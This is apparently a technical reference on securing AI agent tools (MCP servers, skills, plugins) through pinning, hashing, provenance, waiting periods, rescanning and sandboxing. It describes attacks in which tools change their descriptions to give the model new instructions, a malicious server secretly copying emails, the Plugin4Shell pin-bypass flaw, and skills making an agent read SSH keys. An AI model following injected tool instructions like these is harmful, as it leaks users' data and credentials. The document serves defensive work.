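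Testing a tool's behaviour, as in the *ProbeID* field test, catches some changes that don't show up in the files. In a separate experiment with an agent whose tools had drifted, altered answers contaminated 15 of 16 tasks, and checking the tools first cut this to nine. The agent's measured success rate was the same either way, so a user judging by results would have had little warning. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a tool that steals data while giving the right answers. Postmark-mcp would probably have passed the test, because it sent each email as requested and only added a recipient.

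### What a hash and a new scan would show

In the last column below, "yes" means the scan would cover the changed material, though it might not detect that the material is harmful.

| What changes | Example | Does the installed package's hash change? | Would a new scan see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release by the same author | postmark-mcp; the cloned skills on skills.sh | Yes, once the new version is installed | Yes, if it scans that version |
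| Repository owner | SkillJacking | Not until the new owner's files are installed | It would see new files, but not the transfer itself |
| Target of a moving reference | "Latest" fetching a newer postmark-mcp | Yes, when the host or installer fetches it again | Yes, if the scanner reads the same copy |
| Dependency | Servers reinstalled at the same version | No | Only if it also scans the installed dependencies |
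| Linked web page | AIR's June 2026 demonstration | No | Only if it follows the link after the change |
| Remote server's code | No confirmed attack; services behind local tools have changed | No, because the code isn't in any installed package | Not the code, only differences in the server's answers |
| Remote server's tool descriptions | Invariant Labs' rug pull | No | Yes, if it connects to the live server after the change |
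| Host's model | Different results from the same pairs of skills | No | Only if it runs the skill with the new model |

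## What does version pinning guarantee, and where does it fail?

Version pinning is the usual defence against drift. A pin would have kept a postmark-mcp user on a clean release after the developer published one that copied emails. But a pin can fail if someone points the reference at different code, if it doesn't cover the whole program, or if the host never checks what it received.

### Version numbers, tags, commits and content hashes

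Pins differ mainly in who could change the files behind them. A version number is only as reliable as the registry that keeps it. npm doesn't let publishers reuse a number, and ClawHub never alters a version record, so on either registry `1.2.0` should lead to the same files next year unless somebody breaks into the registry or its operators break their own rule. Elsewhere, a version number may not tie users to particular files at all. In a remote server's registry entry, it labels code that the operator can replace. In an Agent Plugins manifest, according to GitHub's documentation of the format, it is optional text that the author enters.

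A Git tag such as `v1.2.0` can be moved to a different commit, so pinning to a tag does not guarantee that the code stays the same. In March 2025, an attacker pointed the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a build component used by more than 23,000 GitHub repositories, at malicious code. Projects that followed the tags ran that code, while projects that had pinned an earlier commit did not.

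A commit is much harder to tamper with because Git computes its hash from the files, the earlier history and details such as the author and date. Changing any of these creates a new commit with a different hash, so a review of one commit stays valid for that commit. Most repositories still use SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git has since added a defence against that attack, and a stolen maintainer account is a far more likely problem.

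A content hash is computed from the delivered package, usually with SHA-256, so it doesn't depend on changes to the repository or on which machine delivered the file. For container images, this hash is called a digest.

| Pin | Who could change what it delivers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The registry, or the publisher if the registry allows it | Dependencies; remote code |
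| Git tag | Anyone with enough access to the repository | Everything in the repository |
| Commit | Nobody, if the host checks what it received | Anything fetched from outside the repository |
| Content hash | Nobody, if the host checks what it received | Anything outside the hashed package |

A hash protects the user only if an attacker can't rewrite the stored hash. If a plugin's own manifest held the hash, an attacker who changed the plugin's files could change the hash too. The user, the host or the marketplace therefore has to store the hash outside the plugin.

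For a local MCP server, the pin usually goes in the host's settings. Chi, in *Pin your MCP server versions*, complains that most getting-started guides give a launch command with no version, so the host runs whatever npm considers the latest release when it starts. The user also has no record of which release sent yesterday's emails. An exact version fixes both problems for the tide-table server:

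```json
"tides": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "tide-server@1.2.0"]
}
```

Python's `uvx` launcher pins a version with `tide-server==1.2.0`, and a Docker command can name the image by digest. Chi prefers digests to image tags because a tag can later point to a different image.

### Lockfiles

The setting above names one package, but that package probably uses others. A *lockfile* lists every package in an installation, including the ones that other packages bring in, with an exact version and usually a content hash for each. In simplified form, with invented names and hashes, it might look like this:

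```
package           version   hash             needed by
tide-server       1.2.0     sha256:4be1...   the user
request-checker   3.8.1     sha256:a07c...   tide-server
date-tools        2.0.4     sha256:77f3...   request-checker
```

When someone installs from the lockfile, the installer fetches the versions it lists and stops if a hash doesn't match. A new release of `date-tools` has no effect until somebody updates the lockfile, and a colleague can see the changed line and question it.

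Chi recommends treating a host's MCP settings like a lockfile, by keeping them in a repository and changing a version only on purpose. This is good practice, but the settings don't fix the versions of a server's dependencies as a lockfile does. Each time npm installs `tide-server@1.2.0` afresh, it resolves the dependencies again and may pick different releases, as in the *ProbeID* field test. Chi's description of a pinned version as a contract to run one exact build is therefore too strong for servers launched this way.

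npm leaves an ordinary lockfile out of the packages it publishes, so an author's lockfile doesn't control which dependency versions users install. A user can install the server in a folder with its own lockfile and have the host launch that copy, or use a container image that includes the dependencies and pin the image by digest. The same precautions apply if a skill's instructions include installing a package.

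### Unchanged, traceable and safe

A matching hash, a valid signature and a favourable review each support a different claim, but product pages tend to use words such as "verified" for all three.

*Integrity* means that the bytes are unchanged. If the hash of `tide-server` 1.2.0 on a user's machine matches the hash a reviewer recorded, the user has the file the reviewer read. The match doesn't show who made the file.

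The claim that a known builder made the package from known source code is about provenance. The supporting evidence is normally a signed statement, and Sigstore, an open-source project, is a common way to produce one. For the tide-table server, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The author releases version 1.2.0, and a build service such as GitHub Actions turns the source code into a package.
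2. The build service proves its identity to Sigstore, whose certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
3. The service uses the certificate to sign a statement that links the package's hash to the repository, the commit and the build instructions.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to Rekor, a public log that anyone can search.
5. The user's installer checks the signature and compares the repository in the statement with the one the user expected.

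Red Hat, where Sigstore began, stresses that this leaves the author with no long-lived signing key to steal. It also recommends Trusted Publishing, in which npm or PyPI uses short-lived tokens to accept releases from one repository and one workflow. Trusted Publishing shows who triggered a release, and a provenance statement also shows what built it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how far such a statement can be trusted. At its lowest build level, the statement only has to exist. The second level requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires the service to keep its signing keys away from the project's build scripts, so that a compromised project can't forge the statement.

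According to Red Hat, npm and PyPI already support Sigstore-backed provenance, so a developer can provide it for a local MCP server without running a signing system. Provenance is less useful for a typical skill, because someone who copies a folder from GitHub gets the source files directly, with no build step in between. The commit and the repository's owner are most of what there is to know about the files' origin.

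Neither integrity nor provenance shows that a package is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp could have published version 1.0.16 with an accurate provenance record showing that the developer's own project had built it. In a campaign like TrojanPony, where attackers use an honest developer's stolen credentials, the record could point to that developer's repository. Provenance is better at exposing a package uploaded without going through the usual repository, but only if the installer rejects packages that lack the expected record. It also helps investigators trace a bad package to one commit and one build.

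### Docker's commit pins

Docker requires the entry for each local server in its catalogue to name the exact commit that Docker should build. An automated check rejects proposals whose commit is missing or malformed. Docker's authoring tool fills in the commit, so the requirement adds little work for authors.

Pins like these would soon go out of date if somebody had to update them by hand, so a nightly job checks each server's source repository for newer commits and opens a separate proposal for every server that has one. Each proposal then goes through the same review by AI agents and staff as a new server in the catalogue. Docker argues that this gives it the security of fixed references without the maintenance work. This is true as long as the review is good, because the job doesn't check whether a newer commit is better.

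Users can check an image's signature with the cosign tool, which also confirms that the signature is in a transparency log. Docker's example command downloads the public key from the main branch of one of its GitHub repositories, so the key itself is not pinned to a fixed version. An intruder who could change that branch might replace the key, so a cautious user would save a copy of it.

The commit pin fixes the source code Docker builds from, but not necessarily the image a user runs. Docker's examples refer to images by the tag `latest`, which points to a new image each time Docker publishes a build. Each new image has been through Docker's process, but a company that reviewed one build itself should pin that image's digest. The digest also fixes the libraries inside the image, which could differ between two builds of the same commit if the project has no lockfile.

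### How skills and plugins are pinned

The usual instructions for installing skills from skills.sh do not include a pin. On ClawHub, a version number is a reasonable pin for anyone who trusts the registry.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Copilot install plugins through marketplaces, which are catalogue files, usually in a Git repository, that list where to fetch each plugin. In both products, the catalogue's owner can pin a plugin to one commit by adding a `sha` field to its entry. GitHub requires the full 40-character hash and promises that such installs are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves".

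| What someone wants to pin | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| A plugin in its own Git repository | Branch, tag or commit | Branch, tag or commit |
| A plugin stored inside the marketplace's repository | Follows the marketplace | Follows the marketplace |
| The marketplace itself | Branch or tag only | Branch, tag or commit |

The simplest kind of marketplace entry points to a folder in the marketplace's own repository and has no `sha` field, so the plugin changes whenever that folder does. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can pin a marketplace to a branch or tag but not to a commit. Copilot has let users pin a whole marketplace to a commit since version 1.0.70, according to a copy of its documentation on git.cynarski.dev. This pins the catalogue and every plugin stored in the marketplace's repository, but plugins stored elsewhere still need their own pins.

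Marketplaces don't always use pinning, even where it is supported. Change notes in the git.cynarski.dev copy of awesome-copilot, the marketplace built into Copilot, show that one plugin's entry named a commit and another's named a tag, which the plugin's author could move.

Version pinning is optional for Claude Code plugins. Anthropic documents `ref` and `sha` for plugin sources, and its own plugin directory publishes particular commits. Red Hat wrote on 18 August 2026 that plugin updates have no version pinning and no content hash, so anyone who reruns the installation gets whatever is on the default branch. This is wrong as a general rule, but it fits entries that give neither field. A month later, AIR described the pinned case, in which reviewers pin plugins to exact commits as the industry's normal defence against rug pulls.

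Red Hat's argument about content hashes is stronger if the term is taken strictly, because a commit identifies a state of the repository, not the installed package. The practical difference is small for a plugin that consists of files copied from that repository. Red Hat advises authors to direct users to a protected release tag instead of the default branch, which changes over time. A protected tag is better than the default branch, but a marketplace that can specify a commit should do so.

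An ordinary user doesn't control the pin in either product. The marketplace's owner writes the `sha` field, and when the owner changes it, people who update get the new commit. A user who installs a "pinned" plugin therefore relies on the owner to review each change, and may not know whether anybody does.

A plugin's version can also be a commit hash without the plugin being pinned to that commit. According to GenAI Unplugged's *How to Create a Claude Code Plugin*, Claude Code uses the commit hash as the version if a plugin distributed through Git gives no version number. The hash identifies exactly what the user has now, but the next update can still install different code.

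A plugin's pin also doesn't cover an npm package that its MCP settings launch, so the launch command needs a pin of its own.

### Plugin4Shell: four hosts that didn't check

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how four of the most widely used coding agents handled commit pins. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the commit that the marketplace had specified but did not check that the installed files came from it. Somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install other code while the agent's records still showed the reviewed commit.

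The attacker could be a dishonest author, a thief using a maintainer's account or a new owner of the repository. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its review thorough. Users who had the plugin installed didn't need to click anything, because hosts can fetch plugin updates automatically. According to AIR, only a change to the host fully restores the guarantee, since the host turns the pin into files on the user's machine. The fix is a short check after the host fetches a plugin, in which it works out which commit the files actually belong to and stops if that isn't the pinned one.

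AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. Their responses differed widely:

| Product | First fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Fixed; released on 16 June 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed; AIR confirmed it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No sign of a fix in its changelog on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product |

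Up-to-date copies of Claude Code and Codex include the fix. Google told AIR in August that it would not fix Gemini CLI, and it had already moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI. For anyone still using Gemini CLI, a commit pin does not protect against the owner of a plugin's repository. It is safest for Copilot users to assume the same until GitHub announces a fix, despite the assurances about pinned installs in its plugin reference.

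The companies said little in public. OpenAI's changelog has an entry about verifying the commits of Git plugins, but the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list changes such as scrolling and loading speed, not the fix. An administrator who updates only when the notes mention security could easily have skipped that release. The Hacker News reported on 18 September that the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and that none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Many companies find outdated software by searching for CVE numbers, which would not have turned up this flaw.

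Some of AIR's claims about the flaw are inflated. AIR calls it the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but GitGuardian had disclosed the flaw in Smithery's build system almost a year earlier. AIR's "millions" refers to vulnerable agents, not attacked ones. AIR also says that its own marketplace and filter were not affected. None of this changes the central finding, which the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support.

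Plugin4Shell removed, without any visible sign, the extra protection that organisations believed they got from pinning plugins. Pinned plugins became no more dangerous than unpinned ones, since a repository's owner can always change what unpinned users receive next. A company that still depends on Copilot's pins can copy each reviewed plugin into its own marketplace repository, where the original author can't change it.

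### Approval tied to a name in Cursor

An approval is also a kind of pin, because it is supposed to apply to what the user saw. In 2025, the security company Check Point found that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name in a settings file. If somebody later changed the launch command under that name, Cursor ran the new command without asking. The flaw is known as CVE-2025-54136, or MCPoison.

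According to Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?*, Cursor ran whatever command was under the approved name each time the user opened the project. The danger was greatest in shared projects, where a colleague or an intruder could edit the settings file after everyone had approved it. A version pin in that file would not have helped, because whoever changed the command could also change or delete the pin.

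Cursor 1.3, released in July 2025, asks for approval again whenever an entry in the settings changes. Practical DevSecOps recommends keeping the settings file in Git so an unexpected edit shows up in code review.

The guide presents Cursor's flaw as a demonstration of the rug pull in which a server changes its tool descriptions. The two are related because in both cases the host keeps accepting a name after what it refers to has changed. But Cursor's flaw involved a command in a local file, and fixing it doesn't make a host detect when a server sends a new description.

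### Pinning a tool definition

A host can detect a changed description by storing a hash of each tool definition that the user approves, such as those from the tide-table server at the beginning of this reference.

The same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and either would change the hash without changing the meaning. The host therefore first puts the definition into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces:

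```
{"description":"Returns today's high and low tides for a harbour. Use for tides, not for weather.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"harbour":{"description":"Harbour name, e.g. Whitby","type":"string"}},"required":["harbour"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_tide_times","title":"Tide Times"}
```

It then computes a hash of this text. In Python, both steps fit in a few lines:

```python
def fingerprint(tool):
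    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True,
                      separators=(",", ":"), ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

This is good enough for one program comparing its own results. Different programs that need to produce the same hash must also agree on details such as how to write numbers. RFC 8785, a published standard, describes one way to do this.

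When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its definition with the server's launch command or web address. At each later connection, the host requests the tool definitions, hashes them and compares the results with the stored hashes before passing any of the text to the model. If a hash differs, the host withholds the tool, shows the user the old and new text side by side, and asks for approval again. A tool with no stored hash is new and also needs approval.

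Suppose the approved definition has a hash beginning `51c8` (all the hashes here are invented). Later connections might turn out like this:

| What has changed since approval | New hash | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| The server lists the fields in a different order | `51c8...` | Connects as usual |
| The description now ends "Use for tides and weather." | `e2a7...` | Asks again |
| The text explaining the harbour field is different | `0b94...` | Asks again |
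| The program now sends every harbour name to an advertiser, with the same definition | `51c8...` | Connects as usual |

The third row shows why the host should hash the whole definition. The model reads each input's explanation as well as the main description, so a host that checked only the main description would miss a harmful instruction placed elsewhere.

The last row shows the method's main limitation. The hash covers only the tool definitions the server sends, so the server's code can change completely without changing the hash. The malicious release of postmark-mcp could have passed this check because adding its hidden recipient required no change to any tool definition. Harmful text in a tool's results would also pass, since the results arrive only after the agent calls the tool.

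Invariant Labs, which described the MCP rug pull, built this kind of check into its scanner, MCP-Scan, and called it tool pinning. A scanner compares definitions only when somebody runs it, so a host that compares them at every connection leaves less time for a change to go unnoticed. A separate proposal from 2025, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, would have providers sign each version of a definition so that a host could also check who issued it.

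An MCP server can notify clients when its tools change, but Practical DevSecOps says that the protocol doesn't require a host to get approval again when a description changes. The guide adds that most hosts tie trust to a tool's name and accept the new text silently. It doesn't list the hosts or say how it tested them, so "most" is best read as an impression. A host can detect these changes without a change to the protocol, because every tool definition it receives contains all the text it has to hash.

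Developers often change tools for ordinary reasons, and frequent approval prompts could make the check less useful. A server that put today's date in a description would trigger a prompt every day. People who keep approving harmless changes may stop reading them, so a host should show exactly which words changed, not just ask whether to continue.

For a local server, a user can close most of the remaining gap by also pinning the package and its dependencies. With a remote server, the user has no code to hash. The operator could publish a signed provenance record for the latest build, but the user would still need evidence that the server was running that build.

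## How should updates, removals and permissions be handled after installation?

Someone who accepts every update immediately gets security fixes early, but also any attack published under a trusted name. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications rely on. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

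Someone who pins a version and never updates it avoids such releases but also misses every later fix. *YUL* (2026), a paper on dependency security for coding agents, calls a dependency *stale* when a project's settings don't fetch the latest release, and warns that stale versions expose a project to flaws that attackers already know and exploit. A sensible policy therefore allows updates, but only after a delay, a check of the new version, or both.

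### Waiting before an update

A waiting period, or *cooldown*, makes an installer choose the newest release that has reached a set age. A user with a seven-day cooldown stays about a week behind the latest release, whereas a user who pins a version and forgets about it falls further behind with each new release.

Package managers have added this feature quickly. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that pnpm and Yarn, two JavaScript installers, offered it from September 2025 and npm from February 2026. For npm, one line in its settings file is enough:

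```
min-release-age=7
```

PyPI recommends setting a wait for the whole machine so that it applies to every installation. It should then also cover the packages a server brings in, whose versions aren't fixed by a launch command such as `tide-server@1.2.0`. Skills have the same gap. Li and colleagues describe a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a script named a package without a version. Anyone controlling that package could make it malicious after the review without changing any file in the skill. A lockfile closes this gap, while a wait only gives other people time to notice the bad release.

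Recommended waits range from one day to more than a week. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026 (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Tassio (2026) recommends eight days, based on detection times in GitHub's database of security advisories. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories before the wait became a default and found that 135 had adopted one. Of those that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. This shows what developers find tolerable, but the study didn't measure whether the delays stopped any attacks.

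### How long malicious releases stay available

Registries usually remove malicious versions of popular packages within hours:

| Package | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | 30 minutes | AWS |
| Bitwarden CLI, April 2026 | 93 minutes | AWS |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | AWS |
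| node-ipc, May 2026 | Under 24 hours | AWS |

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used a maintainer's stolen account or token, covering 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait at least 40. The remaining release has no known removal time, so a seven-day wait might have kept that one out too.

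To see the drawback of a seven-day wait, suppose the tide-table server's author publishes two legitimate updates in one week, and an attacker with a stolen token publishes a malicious release between them that stays available for the median time.

| Release | Published | Contents | Installed with no wait | Installed with a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 | 1 March | Ten more harbours | 1 March | 8 March |
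| 1.2.2 | 3 March, 09:00 | Malware, which npm removes at 12:06 | 3 March, if the host starts the server in those three hours | Never |
| 1.2.3 | 4 March | Fix for a flaw that outsiders can exploit | 4 March | 11 March |

Getting the extra harbours a week late does little harm. Getting the fix a week late is more serious, because the flaw stays unpatched in the meantime and the published fix may show attackers where to look.

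Security fixes therefore need an exception to the wait. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and PyPI advises people who set a wait to also run a vulnerability scanner so they know when a fix is urgent. The exception should depend on an advisory from someone other than the author. If a release note were enough, an attacker could skip the wait by describing malware as an urgent fix.

### What a wait can miss

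These detection times come mostly from popular packages that security companies watch closely, so they may not apply to skills and MCP servers. Koi disclosed the malicious postmark-mcp release eight days after the developer published it, so a seven-day wait would have allowed installation a day before the disclosure, unless the developer had already deleted the release. An obscure skill might get no attention in its first week.

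Attacks through skills may also take longer to detect. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it detected attacked during installation, when a monitored test machine can catch them. A harmful instruction in a `SKILL.md`, however, does nothing until an agent follows it. Datadog warns that code which doesn't run at installation takes longer to discover, and that patient attackers may delay their malware until common waiting periods have passed. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also lists dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer and compromised build systems among the attacks that waiting does little to stop.

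*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install new releases works only because people who don't wait get hacked first. This is partly right, since PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, some of whom may have been victims. But researchers also scan new releases without waiting for victims, and PyPI automatically blocked the malicious telnyx release after trusted reporters flagged it. If everyone waited, scanners would still check new releases, though probably with fewer clues.

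*package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of under a week. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that such windows date from a time when few people waited, so they can't show what would happen if waiting became normal. The same objection applies to Santos-Grueiro's replay. It limits predictions about the whole ecosystem, but a user who starts waiting today still benefits from current detection times.

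A waiting period can also fail to protect users. Since version 11, pnpm's default one-day wait lets a newer release through when no older one fits, but current versions strictly enforce a wait that the user sets explicitly. A wait also needs a trustworthy publication time. Anyone making a Git commit can choose its date, so a host installing skills from GitHub would have to record when it first detected each commit. A wait can't delay changes to a remote server.

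Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional pnpm rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait would have missed, so the two measures together caught all 41 in the replay. That result depends on the assumption that the malicious releases carried no evidence of origin, and Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have added enough to pass the rule in 15 of the 17 cases.

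The rule also blocked legitimate packages, including the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those 16 failed to install because of a single security fix, version 6.3.1 of the semver package, which a maintainer had published by hand. At least 994 public repositories now list that fix as an exception.

### Reviewing the difference between versions

Someone who has already reviewed version 1.2.0 can start with the changes in 1.2.1, which are usually much shorter than the whole package. The one line added to postmark-mcp would have been easier to find this way than by rereading the full program.

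Such reviews are central to Docker's nightly job, which proposes newer commits for the servers in its catalogue. A problem with one server doesn't delay updates to the others, and each proposal leaves a record of who approved the change. Docker published part of a report on an update to a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. The update spanned 23 commits, and its changes included moved folders, a new component and tighter permissions for the project's build system. The AI reviewer rated the overall risk as medium.

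A reviewer who reads only the differences between versions can miss an attack spread over several small updates, or a new line that is dangerous only in combination with old code. Docker therefore said it also intended to run full reviews regularly. Scanning each complete version serves the same purpose and takes less work, and the reviewer can concentrate on new findings.

The proposal must also wait for the review. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which other automated tools merged 8.17% of Dependabot's proposals. Automatic merging is convenient for trusted packages with good tests, but tests written for ordinary features would probably not detect an extra recipient on an email.

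### Alerts about changed tool descriptions

A host or gateway that stores a hash of each approved tool definition can detect every change to it, but most changes will be legitimate. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* lists the usual causes, such as maintainers rewording descriptions in new releases and developers frequently editing the text while building a server. Badly designed checks also raise alerts when the same tools arrive in a different order, because they hash the server's whole reply.

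To keep a security team from ignoring the alerts or switching them off, trackr.live suggests checking whether the server's version number changed along with the text. If both changed, the cause is probably an ordinary release, and the new text can go into a queue for approval. If only the text changed, someone should look at it immediately.

| Version number | Tool definition | Sensible response |
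|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Withhold the new text until someone approves it |
| Unchanged | Changed | Withhold the tool and investigate urgently |
| Changed | Unchanged | Review and scan the new code, if it is available |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No alert, though a remote server's code may still have changed |

The comparison determines how urgent an alert is, but it can't show that a change is safe. An attacker can give a malicious release a new version number, as happened with postmark-mcp. The operator of a remote server can likewise raise the version it reports whenever the text changes. Even a change that looks routine should therefore wait for approval.

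trackr.live also suggests raising the priority of an alert when the new text gives orders to the model or mentions files that hold passwords. It advises against using such patterns alone, because honest tools mention files and keys too. All this is advice from practice, with no measurements of how many alerts it removes or attacks it catches. It also works best for remote servers, whose traffic a company can send through a gateway. A local server exchanges messages with the host inside one computer, so the host itself has to make the comparison.

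### Rescanning and removal

Rescanning old versions as scanners improve matters most for people who pin versions, since they may run one long after its author has replaced it. A company can keep a copy of everything it approves and rescan the copies when the scanner's rules change, starting with tools that can access valuable accounts. A public registry's daily rescan is less useful to people who have already installed a skill unless somebody tells them the new result.

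Registries can act quickly once they know of a problem. PyPI (2025) dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. But these times don't include the delay between the upload and the first report, which was 1 hour and 19 minutes in the LiteLLM case.

Removal leaves installed copies in place, though users of ordinary packages may get a warning. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, its malware advisories and the Dependabot alerts based on them cover eight package ecosystems, including npm and PyPI. An alert could therefore reach a company that lists a local MCP server's package as a dependency. Agent skills aren't among the eight, so someone who copied a skill from GitHub shouldn't expect an alert.

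A host could instead refuse to load an item that a registry has withdrawn. *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, recommends that the host check a revocation service whenever it loads a skill. The service could withdraw one version by its content hash, everything signed with a stolen key, or everything from one publisher.

OWASP would let the host remember the answer for a limited time. If that limit were one hour, the host could keep loading a skill for up to an hour after it was withdrawn. The designers would also have to decide what the host should do when it can't reach the service, since refusing every skill could stop people from working, while allowing them all would give attackers a reason to block the connection.

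OWASP describes the design but reports no test of it. The Agent Skills format doesn't include a revocation check, and Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves distribution to others, so it is safest to assume that an installed copy will keep working until somebody removes it. After a confirmed attack, that means:

1. Stop the host or disconnect the server.
2. Find every machine with the affected version, including copies under other names.
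3. Delete the files, along with any cached or central copy that could restore them.
4. Compare the host's settings and standing instructions with a known good copy, because a skill may have changed them.
5. Replace every password and key that the skill or server could have read.

The last step is easy to neglect once the files are gone, but deleting malware does not stop an attacker from using a key they already have. StepSecurity's *56 supply chain attacks in 12 months* reports that the campaign behind the LiteLLM attack took 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations in five days and used stolen credentials to compromise further packages.

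### Private registries, approved lists and inventories

A company can put its own registry between its staff and the public ones, so that staff don't receive a new release until someone adds it to the company's registry. OWASP recommends keeping an internal copy of approved skills for this purpose. It also cites the security company Trail of Bits, which argues that scanning can't replace a curated marketplace with pinned versions and control over who may publish.

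JFrog's *Agent Plugins Repositories* describes one such product, which is still in beta. It stores each plugin as a ZIP file and can attach a signed record of how the company published it. Claude Code can install plugins from it directly, while Cursor, Codex and VS Code need JFrog's command-line tool.

JFrog says the product guarantees immutability, but according to its own documentation, anyone with permission to overwrite files can upload a different plugin under the same name and version. A company that wants fixed versions should withhold that permission and record hashes elsewhere. The product also can't fetch plugins from an outside registry on demand, so someone has to upload each one, which takes more work but gives the company a chance to review it.

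Approved lists, such as GitHub's company-wide plugin settings, control what a host will accept. GitHub's separate list for MCP servers can identify a server by web address, command or name. A name is little guide to what will run, and an address fixes the operator, who can still change the code. A command can include an exact version, which makes it the most useful of the three for a local server. GitHub also allows approved overrides for particular teams, so whoever grants one should check that it doesn't allow a source the company meant to exclude.

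When a registry removes a skill, a company needs to know who has it. An inventory entry for `csv-summary` might read:

```
item          csv-summary
source        GitHub repository, commit 3f9ac1...
content hash  9f2c41...
installed     Claude Code on 14 laptops
approved      1 December 2026, data team
access        CSV files only, no network
credentials   none
```

The company can use the hash to search for renamed copies. Reviewers can compare the access line with the next update and use it to identify which keys to replace after an attack. JFrog's tool can list installed plugins and check for updates, but its command to update everything covers only plugins that the tool installed. A plugin that a developer added another way could stay on an old version after an apparently complete update.

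### Permissions that limit the damage

Access limits still help when review, scanning and a waiting period have all failed to stop an attack. Suppose a malicious update makes `csv-summary` read the user's SSH keys and send them to a stranger. A sandbox that exposes only the folder with the spreadsheet would prevent the skill from reading the keys. If the sandbox also blocked network access, the skill couldn't send out the spreadsheet's contents either.

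The limits have to apply to the agent as well as the script, because the skill's instructions could otherwise make the agent read the keys with the host's own tools. A user can, for example, run an unfamiliar skill in a separate session with few tools and no access to valuable accounts.

StepSecurity says stored secrets, unpinned versions and open outbound network access recur as weaknesses across the 56 attacks it tracked. Its report gives some evidence from real attacks that network controls help. After attackers compromised axios, a popular JavaScript package, StepSecurity's monitoring tool recorded the malware contacting its operators from an automated build. The company says the tool can also block such connections if the user has listed permitted destinations. StepSecurity sells the tool and gives no failure rate, so this shows that the method can work but not how often.

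Network limits can't stop misuse of a permitted service. The malicious postmark-mcp server sent hidden copies of emails through the email service it legitimately needed, so a list of allowed network addresses would not have blocked them. Asking the user to approve each email might not have helped either, because the server added the extra recipient after the model made its request. A limit on recipients at the email service would have been more useful, if the service offered one.

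Narrow credentials reduce what a compromised server can do with its account. In an example from trackr.live, the server's token can read only one code repository, so a compromise exposes at most that repository. If the server held a broad cloud key instead, the same attack could expose everything the key opens. Narrow credentials are one of the few limits available for remote servers, since a sandbox on the user's computer doesn't confine code running elsewhere. The user can also keep sensitive files out of any session connected to the server.

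### OWASP's advice and the evidence behind it

The OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 lists ten kinds of risk from agent skills. According to *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, OWASP published version 1.0 on 17 August 2026. Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* notes that the numbering follows a pipeline and doesn't rank the risks by severity.

OWASP rates the severity of its second entry, Supply Chain Compromise, as critical. Besides revocation and an internal registry, it recommends pinning every nested dependency by hash, scanning those dependencies, keeping public logs of registry changes, and requiring approval before a skill changes in production. It also tells companies to treat a repository's agent settings as executable code, because a host may act on them as soon as someone opens the project. For emergency updates, it suggests looking for registries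 that require two people to approve the change. That rule would also suit a company's own exceptions to a waiting period.

OWASP wants a skill's signature to cover `SKILL.md` and every declared resource file, but its sample code for checking a skill hashes a single file. Someone who ran it only on `SKILL.md` would miss a changed script.

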